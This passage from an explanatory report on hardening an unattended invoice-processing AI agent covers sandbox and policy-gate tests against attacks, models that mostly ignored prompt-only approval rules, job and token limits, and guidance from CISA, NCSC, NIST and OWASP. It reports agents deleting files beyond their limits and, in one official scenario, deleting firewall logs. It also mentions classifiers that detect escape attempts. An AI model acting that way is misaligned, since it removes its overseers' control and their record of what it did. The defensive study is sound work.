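Adding the sandbox cut successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%, so the policy rules account for only part of the protection. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of harmless tasks. For example, the gate allowed work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's own folder. Owners can avoid many such refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders.

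The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close agreement is partly luck, because none of those five was among the five that the simulation had predicted. In one of them, the agent deleted a file on a different disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented. Jing also compared 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and off. Turning it off let through 45 attacks that it had refused, and no attack changed in the other direction.

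Jing also tested whether instructions alone would prevent dangerous actions. The prompt told three models to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Of 59 disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. These rates would be lower in a well-designed unattended job, where an unanswered request for approval would count as a refusal. Jing counted each request as permission, on the assumption that the agent would approve itself, and GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of all its calls. The same assumption applies to the table above.

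Even so, the answers were too inconsistent to rely on. Each model judged every case five times at the setting meant to minimize variation. All five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

Jing, the study's only author, tested their own system on one Windows computer. The attacks were mostly file operations and commands, so neither the 7.7% nor the 11.1% predicts how an invoice job would perform. The study still gives a good reason to test controls by running real attacks against decoys, because Jing found four faults this way and none by reviewing the design. One fault made the system refuse valid requests, which looked like extra caution.

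### Who can start a job, and for how long

GitHub checks a person's role in the project before the agent starts. Libre-Chip's *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a copy of a reference file for the product, adds that jobs triggered by proposed code changes ignore those from outside copies of the project unless the owner allows them. An owner can also limit how often one user starts a job, for example to five times an hour. By default, that limit exempts people who can already change the project, so it wouldn't slow an attacker who had stolen a maintainer's account.

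These checks don't help the invoice job, because it starts on a schedule and anyone with an email address can supply its input. The company can instead limit how many invoices it accepts from each sender per night and send the rest to a clerk. GitHub also prevents changes made by its standard automation account from triggering further jobs. The invoice job needs a similar rule for automatic replies, or a question it sends to a supplier could start an endless exchange with the supplier's software.

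GitHub's agents stop after 20 minutes by default, but the other jobs in the same workflow can run for six hours unless the owner sets a shorter limit. The invoice run should take about five hours under the token limits set earlier, so the company could stop it after six. It could also limit each model call to two minutes to keep one slow invoice from taking up the whole night.

GitHub's *Cost Management* describes limits on tokens and on the number of steps an agent takes. A daily token limit stops the agent from running once earlier runs have used the allowance, but it is off by default and counts each user's runs separately. If a project let outsiders start the job, an attacker with ten GitHub accounts would have ten allowances, so the project still needs the provider's cap on its whole account.

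### Logs and automatic stopping

A hijacked job may tamper with the record of what it did. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, someone asks an update-installing agent to also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because it has permission to. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs. GitHub records activity at the firewall, the model proxy and the tool gateway, all outside the agent's container. The invoice company can likewise have the broker and the posting program send their records to a separate machine that accepts new lines but not changes.

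Logs can also lose records without any attack. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs 31.32% did. Letting only one program write at a time eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The invoice company can check for missing records by comparing totals. Every message must end up as a posted entry, a staged entry or a rejected file, so those three counts should add up to the number of messages received. The number of posted entries should also match the ledger.

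Some events should stop the job automatically, before anyone reads the log. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its internal tests that checks for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

An automatic stop also gives attackers a new way to disrupt the job. If any suspicious invoice ended the run, one hostile PDF could leave 2,000 invoices unbooked. An invoice that only crashes the parser or contains invalid values should still go to a clerk. The company should stop the whole run only for something the controller never does when working properly, such as requesting an unapproved host from the broker, requesting a bank change or using a planted fake credential. The broker should then refuse all further requests, and the staged entries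 should wait for a person.

### What official guidance specifies

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the most detailed official advice with partners including CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. An NCSC summary in New Business advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Because the agencies wrote the guidance together, their agreement is one joint position rather than several independent findings.

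The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, both have controls that apply to parts of the problem. Jing cites two from NIST's general catalogue and one from OWASP's standard for AI systems.

| Guidance | What it specifies | Written for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, the NCSC and partners | Low-risk tasks only; human approval for high-impact actions; permission checks on each request; no write access to logs | Yes |
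| NIST control AC-5 | Separation of duties | No, for information systems generally |
| NIST control AU-9 | Protection of logs from unauthorised change and deletion | No, for information systems generally |
| OWASP control C9.5.3 | A program or policy engine, never the model, decides what an agent may access | Yes |

OWASP's control is the easiest to test, because an owner can see in the code what makes the decision. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take, and OWASP's control also addresses that gap. The joint guidance is broader but often leaves the details to the owner. For example, it recommends rate limits without suggesting figures, and it doesn't define "low-risk".

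The original invoice job clearly doesn't meet that definition of low-risk, because it could redirect a supplier's payments. The redesigned job can post at most €10,000 a night without an order and can't change a bank account. Whether that is low-risk depends on the size of the company, and its managers should decide explicitly and write the decision down.

The guidance also recommends giving an agent more freedom in stages. The company could run the job for a month in a preview mode that posts nothing, and compare its proposed entries with a clerk's. It could then let the job post entries that match an order, and later small entries that don't. If a clerk checked 2,000 proposed entries and found no errors, the true error rate for similar invoices would probably be below 0.15%. That figure would apply only to genuine invoices, so the trial should also include hostile ones that the company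 writes itself.
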